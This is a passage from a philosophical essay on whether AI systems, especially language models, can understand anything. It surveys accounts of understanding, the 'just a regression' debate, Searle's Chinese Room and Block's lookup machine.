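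Paulina Sliwa has objected that the child doesn't know enough. On her view, understanding why something happened is having enough knowledge of why it did, so there is no need for a separate kind of control. Palmira (2019), in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, replies that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, had earlier argued that understanding is a kind of knowledge, against most leading epistemologists of the time. This dispute bears on whether machines can understand, because philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief, and whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial. Chen and colleagues suggest that such accounts could still apply to machines if we replaced beliefs with other representations of the same causes and explanations.

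Hills's account also seems too demanding for some skills. Freeborn gives the example of a physicist catching a ball, who doesn't solve Newton's equations to do it and couldn't put into words how she judges where the ball will land. Freeborn thinks she still has a tacit understanding of the ball's motion, since she reliably adjusts to it in a fraction of a second.

Henk de Regt holds that scientific understanding requires a theory that is intelligible to the scientists who use it. In Freeborn's summary, they must be able to work with the theory qualitatively, without exact calculations. A physicist can look at d = ½gt² and see that doubling the time quadruples the distance. EQUATION gives both distances correctly, but nothing in the program compares them. The usual worry is that de Regt's account adds little to older theories of explanation. In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa defends the view that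 whatever matters in theories of scientific understanding is already in philosophers' accounts of how we know scientific explanations. If so, a scientist who finds a theory intelligible just has a good explanation and knows it well.

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) proposes that we understand something when we have compressed the information about it into a useful form. This requires a "representational kernel" and the ability to generate the information we need from it. The formula for falling objects could be such a kernel, since it is a few symbols long and gives the distance fallen after any time. The second condition rules out a compressed computer file that nobody can open.

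But a compact rule can still be the wrong one. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, "green background means cow" compresses the labels very well, but someone who relied on it would understand little about cows. Freeborn calls this compression of the wrong kind and tries to exclude it in his definition. *Compressing Graphs* instead combines compression with the idea of grasping connections. It treats what we understand as a graph, a network of linked items, that we can compress.

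### Does understanding have to be true, and does it come in degrees?

People can only know what is true, so nobody can know that the Earth is flat. It is less clear whether understanding must also be true. Scientists understand real slopes and markets by using frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents, which don't exist. Elgin and others conclude that some understanding depends on falsehoods. Their opponents reply that the false parts don't contribute to that understanding. On this view, d = ½gt² helps us understand a falling ball because gravity really is the dominant force in short falls, not because the formula assumes there is no air.

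Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, treats accuracy and ability as two separate ways in which understanding can be better. This fits the example of the falling objects, where LOOK-UP is more accurate about the ball at three seconds but EQUATION lets us do more. There may be no single scale that ranks them.

There is much more agreement that understanding comes in degrees. Wei's example is why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who answers that the Sun's gravity keeps it there may count as understanding why in a primary school but not in a university seminar. The child's understanding hasn't changed, only the standard. Wei builds a formal logic for such cases, in which

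Uᵢⁿ φ

means that person i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ is true. Level 1 needs some explanation. Level 2, for everyday understanding, is meant to need an explanation of why the first explanation works, which is what the child in the fire example lacks. Higher levels are for scientists, and ideal understanding would mean meeting every finite level. The logic can also express that one person understands why φ is true better than another does. It doesn't determine what makes one standard higher than another. That could be detail, links with other knowledge, or how well the explanation copes with changed conditions.

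Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be in the near future by interpolating from his tables. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from ellipses with the Sun at one focus, Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and Carl Friedrich Gauss related that law to a field spreading out evenly in three dimensions. Each explained something that the one before had to take for granted. On this account, even Brahe had a little understanding, so a system that mostly interpolates may have some too.

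In Chen and colleagues' framework, depth of understanding can mean different things. On a model-based account, a deeper representation contains principles that are more basic, so Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's. On an ability-based account, someone with a deeper understanding can perform better on a wider range of cases. If understanding also requires a certain history, depth can mean more direct contact with the subject, so a model trained on images and text might understand strawberries better than one trained only on text.

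### Two proposals for machines

Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) suggest that people and large language models might have different modes of understanding. In their account, people build small models of causes, which need little data and give a strong sense of what depends on what and how, while language models pick up enormous numbers of statistical correlations. They saw only limited signs of humanlike abilities in the models of the time, but left open whether correlations on this scale might amount to a new form of understanding. They mention the superhuman predictive ability of AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They expect statistical systems to do best where there is a huge amount of recorded knowledge and performance matters most, and human understanding to do best where data are scarce and causes are strong.

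They also report a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Since the question didn't define that sense, we can't tell how much of the disagreement was about machines and how much was about the meaning of "understand".

Allowing several modes of understanding lets us drop the assumption that machines must understand as we do or not at all. But it makes the word "understanding" less informative unless we can say which successful predictors have no understanding of any kind. Otherwise, we could say that LOOK-UP has its own mode of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer don't specify which predictors lack understanding. They call for new scientific methods that would reveal the mechanisms behind different kinds of intelligence.

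Freeborn does try to draw it. He calls his notion systematic understanding, and defines it for a system S, a target T and a property p of that target. S understands p to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
2. M systematically tracks p without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the parts of M to the parts of T.
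4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

For EQUATION, M is the formula and p is the distance an object falls. The bridge principles are the fixed conventions that the input is in seconds and the output is in metres. The program derives the distance by running the formula. LOOK-UP's entries can also count as a model in a trivial sense, but LOOK-UP fails the second condition.

Freeborn offers two ways to test for memorisation. The first is to change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the prediction stays about the same:

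prediction(ω) ≈ prediction(π(ω))

Here ω is a situation and π is a change that leaves p unchanged, such as new lighting in a photograph of a cat. A system that relies on accidental features of its training examples tends to fail this test. LOOK-UP passes some versions of it too easily. For example, painting the ball red can't affect its answers, because its only input is the time.

The second test, which LOOK-UP fails, is about compression. The length of a description that allows us to recover the data D using a hypothesis H is

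L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of whatever we have to add to get the exact data back. The hypothesis compresses the data only if this total is less than L(D), the length of the plain list. Suppose we have 1,000 distances with five digits each. The plain list takes 5,000 digits. If the formula takes 20 symbols and correcting its errors takes two digits per distance, the total is 2,020. LOOK-UP is the plain list, so doubling the number of examples doubles its length, while the formula stays the same.

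Compression isn't enough by itself, because rules like the one about cows and grass also compress data. The regularities must also belong to the target and hold when irrelevant things change. Freeborn admits that which changes count as irrelevant depends on our interests. Understanding then comes in degrees. A system understands more when it compresses more of the target's stable structure and keeps predicting well under a wider range of changes.

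The bridge principles must be a fixed part of the system in normal use, so in a language model, the thing that understands is often the network together with the software that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs. If researchers find information inside the network with tools that the system never uses, their finding is evidence about M but doesn't show that the system can derive anything from that information.

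The definition is deliberately thin. It doesn't require language, conscious awareness or a model of causes, though Freeborn suggests how one could add the last of these. The obvious objection is that it is too easy to satisfy. EQUATION would fit in one cell of a spreadsheet, yet it meets all four conditions for the distance an object falls, and few people would say that a spreadsheet understands anything. Freeborn can answer that it understands one property, to a small degree, and that he isn't trying to define the everyday word. His definition is useful for comparing systems, but someone who means more by "understand" can accept everything it tells us about a model and still deny that the model understands. (His further claim, that understanding in neural networks is usually "fractured", comes up in a later section.)

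A more pragmatic approach is to ask when attributing understanding is useful. van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, note that we never observe understanding in other people. We attribute it to them because this lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work, and it might be reasonable to treat language models in the same way. This explains why we use the word, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the attribution is correct. LOOK-UP's designer, for example, could predict its answers from the table without attributing understanding to it.

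### Experience, consciousness and moral status

None of the proposals for machines includes the experience requirement. That requirement is most plausible when the thing being understood is itself an experience. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl lacks certain experiences, not vocabulary. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of tickling, which people understand because they have felt it, while a language model can only relate the word to other words.

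Some philosophers think that experience also matters for understanding the physical world. Chen and colleagues, who cite David Bourget and Michaela McSweeney on this debate, give the example of knowing that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth. You may understand this fact better, or differently, after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. If the improvement comes from consciously imagining the difference, a system without consciousness would not gain it. Someone could reply that the image helps because it replaces a large number with an easier comparison, and that a machine could make the comparison without experiencing anything.

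Others reject the experience requirement because feelings of understanding are unreliable. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel pointed out that a bad explanation can leave someone satisfied, and de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. This is a good reason not to equate understanding with an "aha!" moment, but it doesn't refute Turner, whose example is about experiencing love, not about feeling that one has understood it. Chen and colleagues suggest as a compromise that we may need to feel love to build an internal model of it, but that the model constitutes the understanding.

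The experience requirement doesn't help us choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, since we have no reason to think that either program experiences anything. If all understanding requires experience, then neither program understands anything.

Whether a machine understands is a question about consciousness only if we add this requirement. On the other accounts, we could establish that a system understands chemistry by testing its answers, examining its representations and tracing its training, without knowing whether it is conscious. With the requirement, that evidence would not be enough.

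A further question is whether a machine that understands would have moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, and many philosophers think this depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. Chen and colleagues ask what we would owe to sentient machines, an ethical concern for anyone who tries to build systems that understand through experience. If understanding grief requires having felt it, a machine that understood grief would be sentient, and we would have a strong reason to take its interests into account. But on an ability-based or model-based account, understanding doesn't imply sentience, so it wouldn't give a machine moral status if moral status depends on sentience. Nor would a lack of understanding show that a machine has no moral status. A newborn baby understands very little, but it can feel pain, and that is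 enough for its interests to matter.

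## If a model is a regression, does it follow that it does not understand?

People who call a language model "just a regression" usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. A language model is a regression.
2. No regression understands anything.
3. So a language model doesn't understand anything.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. We have seen that a base model is a regression, but that the description fits more loosely after reward training and doesn't fit a whole chatbot with tools. Still, someone who thinks a base model understands nothing is unlikely to change their mind because it has been given a calculator. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that no regression understands.

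Small regressions seem to support that claim. The line fitted to three points doesn't understand anything, and neither does Efron's model of newborn survival, although doctors can learn from its coefficients. Very large regressions can have even less to interpret. In *Fitting very flexible models*, Hogg and Villar (2021) discuss models that fill the gaps between data points, and write that "there are no important meanings to the components of the model"; the details are just choices that give good predictions.

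This is weak evidence about language models. Someone who had only seen ten-line computer programs might have concluded that no program could play chess. When we call a model a regression, we are saying that someone chose its function by fitting it to recorded outputs, but very little about which function they got. Suppose a system that understands something computes a continuous function of bounded inputs. The approximation theorems then imply that some network gives nearly the same answers. On an ability-based account, that network would understand too, though training might never find it. On other accounts, we would have to check its internal representations, its history or whether it is conscious. None of these accounts rules out understanding merely because someone fitted the system to data.

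In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues use "deflationist" for someone who denies that mental terms such as "understand" apply to language models, and "inflationist" for someone who thinks at least some of them do. The better deflationist arguments, which don't rely on small regressions, point to something about how language models work, or how companies make them, that would prevent understanding.

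### Averaging similar texts

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs*, calls a language model a "regression-and-classification engine". (MAMLMs are "modern advanced machine learning models".) Apart from clichés and boilerplate, almost every text of even moderate length is unique, so the model can't look up what came next. DeLong thinks it instead finds the word sequences closest to the prompt and averages their continuations. The result summarises what people typically say in similar situations, which he doesn't count as thinking. He expects more data and computing power to make the interpolation finer, up to a limit. He sees prompting and reinforcement learning as ways of steering the model towards the parts of its training text that contain accurate information.

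This is a stronger argument than the one from small regressions, because it describes a mechanism that could produce fluent text without understanding. But a lot depends on what makes two texts close. Compare these:

- Ann owes Bob £5. She repays £5, so she now owes him …
- Ann owes Bob £5. She borrows £5, so she now owes him …

The texts differ by one word, but the first should continue with "nothing" and the second with "£10". A function that measured closeness by shared words would average the two and give each answer a probability of about one half. A better function has to group texts about repayments together, however people word them. It also has to handle new amounts. If Ann owes £37 and repays £12, the useful texts are those in which £25 remains, whatever the original debt was. A measure of closeness that can find those texts for any pair of amounts has in effect done the subtraction.

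So "averages the continuations of similar texts" could describe a crude word-matching program or one that works out debts correctly. The description also isn't literally accurate for a transformer, because attention averages over the current text and no single kernel smoother describes the whole network.

In February 2026, DeLong asked ChatGPT which seven fighters stood with Duncan the Tall in the fantasy novella *The Hedge Knight*, a question with a definite answer. *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks* (DeLong, 2026) reports nine failures in a row. When he typed in the correct names, ChatGPT replied with another wrong list. DeLong compares people who see understanding in such a system to the admirers of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to onlookers' reactions.

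The failures count against the idea that ChatGPT had a good grasp of the story, but they also fit badly with DeLong's account. As he remarks, the training data must contain many copies of the right list and few wrong ones. A function that simply continued the most similar text should have answered this question easily.

### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender, who coined the term "stochastic parrot" for language models, focuses more on what happens in the reader. In the El País interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that languages have form and meaning, but that in a language we know well, we stop noticing the form and seem to experience the meaning directly. When we read, we automatically consider what the writer believes and is trying to say. Language models manipulate only form, she says, but we read their output the same way.

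In another interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that the mind we imagine behind such text does not exist. She blames the companies for encouraging the illusion. Their chatbots use the word "I", and some show the moving dots that messaging apps display while someone is typing.

This explains why chatbots would seem to understand us even if they didn't. But we read people's writing with the same reflex, and people do have minds, so the reflex alone can't show that we are wrong about chatbots. Bender also doesn't accept good performance as evidence that chatbots understand. Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless execution of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. Bender's case therefore depends on the claim that a system that only ever deals with form can't arrive at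 meaning.

That claim has little to do with regression. It would apply just as well to a handwritten program that had only text to work with. It would be much harder to apply to a regression inside a robot that had learned to talk while seeing and handling the things people were talking about.

### The argument from training history

A third argument starts from how engineers train language models. When a person solves a logic puzzle, we usually explain it by saying that they reasoned. When a language model solves one, we can also explain it by saying that engineers trained the model to predict text that included many solved puzzles. If this training is enough to explain the answer, we don't need to say that the model reasoned.

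Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. In the first, the model's history makes a mental explanation unnecessary, and in the second it makes one impossible. Their example of the second is a 2021 paper by Bender and others, which denies that a model's text expresses any communicative intent because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

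The argument is convincing in at least one case. Human writing is full of descriptions of feelings, so a model that predicts human writing well will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues agree that this explanation plausibly competes with the idea that the model is conscious. Deflationists need to show that the same is true of reasoning and understanding.

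### Just tokens, or just numbers?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why someone who reduces a model to token prediction should stop there. The model contains only arrays of numbers, so by the same reasoning it is "just a number cruncher" and doesn't predict tokens at all.

Engineers adjust a model's parameters to predict tokens, and companies then adjust the same parameters so that the model answers questions and gives advice. Some people think the first step shows that the model does not draw the conclusions it writes. But if optimising a network to predict tokens makes it a token predictor, then optimising it to answer questions should make it a question answerer.

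They support this with two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. Children began to play with it, its makers added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and don't seem to have changed it much since. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber therefore count it as "just a water displacer" that happens to lubricate well. They think language models are more like Play-Doh.

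This argument doesn't cover base models, since their makers optimise them only for prediction. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber give another argument that does. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both work by predicting tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is bad at telling you how to whisk an egg. To explain that, we have to describe what each model has learned about how words and sentences fit together. They compare this with biology, where some theorists tried to explain evolution entirely through competition between genes. Others found that they also had to describe how genes work together in genomes and organisms.

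Neither argument shows that a model understands anything. A pocket calculator answers questions about sums, and its makers designed it to do so, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber leave open whether language models are sensitive to meaning. They argue only that "it predicts tokens" can be true without being a complete description.

### The goal of training and its product

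In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander distinguishes what a system was optimised for from how it works. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about numbers, not about having children. Alexander argues that engineers likewise select a network's parameters for predicting tokens, but the computations inside it need not be about tokens and their frequencies.

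He thinks the parallel is even closer. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when the prediction is wrong. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If this theory is right, learning through prediction doesn't rule out real thought, since people learn that way and still think.

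Alexander also describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line using helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, and in effect compares quantities by rotating the curves. This is next-token prediction, because a line break is a token, but the method involves geometry that would be hard to guess from the training goal.

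Predictive coding is still a theory, and Alexander calls its match with token prediction close but not exact. The comparison with evolution doesn't depend on that theory, but it supports a weaker conclusion than his suggestion that AI systems, like people, do "good, normal thinking". Selection for survival and reproduction also produced mushrooms, which can't do arithmetic. Similarly, a program that searches for good predictions of falling objects could arrive at either LOOK-UP or EQUATION, so we can't tell which kind of system we have from the goal of its training.

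### Does the history explain enough?

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that a model's training history makes mental explanations unnecessary only if the historical explanation competes with the mental one, so that we can't accept both, and is also the better of the two.

Two explanations of the same behavior can often both be true. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by saying that they were thirsty or by describing signals in their nerves, and most people accept both explanations. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning has to explain why signals between neurons don't.

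Training a network to predict text doesn't rule out reasoning, because predicting text involves many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A network might have learned to reason because reasoning helped it predict such text, but we can't tell from the training goal whether it did.

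Where the explanations do compete, deflationists can say that theirs is simpler. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that it is also uninformative. In the Sally–Anne task, which psychologists use with children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. If a model answers correctly because it can represent what other people believe, it should also cope with very different stories about false beliefs. It should fail when someone changes the details if it is only matching surface patterns. "It predicts the next token" is compatible with both results, so it doesn't help us choose between the two explanations. Surface pattern matching is a real rival explanation, but we have to test it rather than infer it from the model's training goal.

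The other version of the argument holds that a model's history makes understanding impossible. Deflationists then have to show that models lack something, such as any representation of the reader's state of mind, and that understanding requires it. Both claims are hard to establish. Models may not lack such a representation, since reinforcement learning from human judgements could teach them a good deal about what people want. It can also be unclear whether a missing feature is necessary. Similarly, some people argue that language models can't be conscious because they have no bodies, but cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires a body.

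Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend only a "modest inflationism". They think it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to a model if we define these states undemandingly and the model meets the definition. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They start from the view that if something talks as though it has a mind, we should assume it has one until we find a reason not to. Bender would dispute this, because she thinks she can explain why we see minds in text that has none behind it. The two sides disagree about whether our tendency to see minds in chatbots is evidence that chatbots have them.

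### Brains as fitted functions

If people understand things and their brains work by fitting functions to data, then fitting functions to data can't rule out understanding. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains work in roughly this way. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable connections each, or 300 million parameters. *Direct-fit to nature* suggests that brains, like artificial networks, use their many parameters to fit the world directly and interpolate between past experiences, without having to find the simple rules that scientists look for.

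They illustrate this with a small network of about 180,600 parameters. Trained on points from a sine wave between −5 and 5, it did well inside that range and failed outside it, like the sine networks described earlier. They then made up a world in which values followed the sine wave only between −5 and 5 and a random path beyond that. After training on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, the same network predicted new points well across the whole range. The sine formula would have been perfect in the first experiment but would have failed over most of this wider range. So a flexible fit can predict better than a simple rule when the world is irregular and data are plentiful.

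This is a proposal about the brain, not an established result. Hasson and colleagues themselves call this kind of interpolation "mindless", describe it as blind to underlying rules and causes, and accept that current models fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks. A deflationist could reply that people understand because they have something besides a fitted function, such as a body, purposes or conscious experience. That may be true, but then models would fail to understand because they lack that extra thing, not because they are regressions.

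### What a doctor needs to know

A deflationist could accept all these replies and still prefer to describe models without the word "understand". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that avoiding the word is harder than it seems. They agree that a language model is a complicated function from text to probabilities, but object that this description applies equally to a model that gives an accurate diagnosis and a model that gives a ludicrous one.

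Suppose a model suggests a surprising diagnosis for a puzzling patient, and the doctor has to decide how far to trust it. Its score on a medical benchmark isn't enough, because a model that scores 95 out of 100 might have got all 90 ordinary cases right and only five of the ten strange ones, and her patient's case is strange. Its record on similar cases is hard to use too, because which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which she doesn't yet know. So she needs to know whether the model's answer depended on how this disease causes these symptoms or on phrases that often occur together in medical text.

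Queloz and Beckmann go through the questions she might ask, and match each with an account of understanding:

- Would the diagnosis change if the relevant facts about the disease changed? This is close to Woodward's idea of grasping how something works.
- Would the model still succeed on new variations of the case? Hills's account requires this sort of control.
- Does the diagnosis fit with what the model says about complications and treatment? Elgin and Kvanvig define understanding through such connections.
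- Has the model compressed its cases into an underlying rule? Wilkenfeld bases understanding on compression.

A deflationist could call what the doctor is looking for "pattern matching that tracks the structure of the domain" instead of "understanding". But she would use the new phrase to draw the same distinctions and the same conclusions about trust. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she has reintroduced the concept under another name, and they call this the reintroduction argument.

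One way to resist is not to rely on the model. Bender recommends asking people we know or going to a library. She tells El Español that adding links to a chatbot's answers doesn't solve everything, because the sources may be unreliable and users who don't click on them won't know whether they match the answer. The doctor could also treat the diagnosis as a suggestion and order a test to check it, in which case it wouldn't matter how the model reached it. This is sensible when a good test exists, but if she has to start treatment before the results arrive, she still has to decide how much to trust the model.

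Another way is to ask the doctor's questions but deny that they are about understanding. We can ask whether a thermometer responds only to temperature or also to air pressure, and whether it would still work on a mountain. We learn from the answers when to trust it, but nobody thinks a good thermometer understands temperature. So we can discuss whether a model is reliable, and even whether it depends on the right causes, without discussing whether it understands.

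Queloz and Beckmann, however, say that a model deserves trust on a type of task if it has "sound circuitry". This is internal structure that corresponds, not by accident, to the parts of the subject that matter and to how they depend on one another, and that would reliably produce correct answers if it controlled the output. A thermometer only has to track one quantity, while a model with sound circuitry for a disease would have to match many connected parts. On a model-based account, a model that uses such structure understands the disease, at least to some degree.

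Bender and Inie quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised researchers for naming the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Suppose we find sound circuitry in a model and call it G0034. On a model-based account, we have found understanding, whatever we call it. But someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience, or contact with the world beyond text, can agree that G0034 is there, trust the model because of it and still deny that the model understands. The reintroduction argument works against deflationists who think that equations and test scores are all we need to know about a model, but not against those who think understanding requires something more.

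Queloz and Beckmann want to change our ordinary concept of understanding to fit language models. When a person explains something well, we expect them to be good at related tasks, but Queloz and Beckmann think this inference often fails for models. The more they change the concept, the less they disagree with a deflationist who would rather use a new word.

### What each side has to add

Deflationists and inflationists can agree about every equation in a model. To conclude that the model doesn't understand, deflationists have to say what understanding requires and show that the model lacks it. DeLong's argument depends on the claim that models rely on superficial similarity between texts, which researchers can test by examining the models' internal workings. Bender's depends on the claim that no system can get meaning from form alone. Someone else might hold that no computation amounts to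 understanding, but this would exclude every computer program, whether or not it is a regression.

Inflationists have just as much left to prove. Even if brains are fitted functions and training for prediction can produce reasoning, it follows only that a language model could understand. To show that a model does understand, they need a theory of understanding on which certain abilities or representations are enough, and evidence that the model has them.

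People can easily mistake a claim about words for a claim about what the mathematics allows, as Murray Shanahan's case shows. He once wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote similar sentences by him as clear statements of the "just next-token prediction" view. Shanahan has since said he doesn't hold that view and wishes he had written more carefully. For example, he would now say we can "cast" many intelligent tasks as next-token prediction, not "reduce" them to it.

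Shanahan asked when it is appropriate to use words such as "belief". He thinks it is reasonable to talk about the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but misleading to talk about its beliefs, because the model is completely passive. With a chatbot, it is natural to say "ChatGPT thinks you wrote this paper", but he wouldn't use "belief" in its full sense. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" belongs in situations where people find things out and adjust what they say and do. As developers add images, tools and perhaps a robot body, he sees less and less need to be cautious with the word, even though the system may still have a next-token predictor at its core.

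## Could a system give all the right answers and understand nothing?

Philosophers and linguists have imagined systems that hold a conversation without understanding any of it. One follows rules, another looks up stored answers, and a third learns patterns in text. If any of these could answer perfectly and still understand nothing, the simplest ability-based account of understanding is wrong. But a real language model resembles some of these systems more than others.

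### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. His example was a program developed by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about restaurants can answer that he didn't.

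Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. He also has rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and passing other characters out of the room. He doesn't know that the characters he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he passes out are answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

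His argument has three steps:

1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese, and a computer that only runs the program doesn't understand it either.

Searle's thought experiment threatens the ability-based account, since the answers are perfect. It also threatens model-based accounts that allow a program to have the right representation. The rules might describe an excellent model of restaurants, but Searle could follow them without knowing that they were about food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the broader target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role.

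The rules could also be the parameters of a language model, with instructions for multiplying them. Searle's argument would then apply to the model because it is a program, whether or not anyone had fitted it to data.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines. He thinks understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, and whether other materials could have them is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. But he doesn't explain which powers of the brain produce understanding, so we can't check whether a computer lacks them.

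### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rules and the stored characters, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

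But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A foetus can be asleep while the woman carrying it is awake. Similarly, a defender of the systems reply can say that the memorised rules produce a second mind in Searle's head, and that this mind understands Chinese although Searle doesn't.

Searle considers a version of this and objects that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. He thinks the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, but the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. We could also describe his stomach as processing information, but we don't conclude that it understands anything.

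These objections show that the systems reply hasn't proved that the system understands. But the reply can block Searle's argument without proving this. If the man and the system can differ in what they understand, we can't infer from the man's ignorance that the system doesn't understand.

Our intuitions about a system of this size are also hard to trust. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Searle would take over 6,000 years to produce one token at one operation per second.

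The philosopher William Lycan raised a related objection about an imaginary robot controlled by an army of people. If you were the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, you would see only other molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they could produce an experience. Block (1981) reports this objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* and agrees that it changes our intuitions, but thinks it has no force when one person does all the work, as in Searle's room.

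The robot reply is to connect the program to the world. If a computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, the computer's symbols for hamburgers could be connected to actual hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because of a causal connection between them.

Searle responds by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he passes out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese from it. His reply again depends on what he knows. On a causal theory, the symbols could refer to hamburgers without his knowing it, just as a neuron in your brain doesn't have to know what you are looking at.

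The robot reply is therefore stronger when combined with the systems reply. Searle admits that we could not resist attributing a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person. He thinks we would stop once we learned that its behaviour came from a formal program, but a functionalist would see no reason to stop.

The Chinese room argument is most convincing if we accept that understanding requires conscious experience. The man in the room is conscious, and nothing in his experience amounts to understanding Chinese. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think a program could produce understanding without consciousness. For them, the lack of anyone in the room who experiences understanding doesn't prove that the system understands nothing.

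### Block's lookup machine

Block had a narrower target, a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test. A judge in the test exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The definition equates intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. His argument applies equally to a definition of understanding as an ability, though he wasn't writing about understanding.

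The number of different hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines that programmers list every one in which at least one side's remarks are sensible. To keep these remarks consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After each further remark from the judge, the machine does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

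The machine responds sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it with a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones seems brilliant, but he copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other.

Block considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is so simple. The comparison suggests a different reason, that other people thought of its answers. Block rejects this in a note, saying the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

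Block allows that more than one kind of processing can be intelligent. He thinks Martians who behaved as we do could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently. He also rejects Searle's general conclusion, because he thinks a system in which a person manipulates symbols can be intelligent if the causal relations among its states mirror those among ours. So Block's machine is a problem for accounts based only on a system's answers, but it supports model-based accounts, in which how the system produces those answers also matters.

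The best reply came from Daniel Dennett, who suggested adding the condition that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. The lookup machine fails this condition. Block considers the new definition an improvement, but points out that the condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who accepts it has agreed with him that sensible answers aren't enough.

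### How big would the table be?

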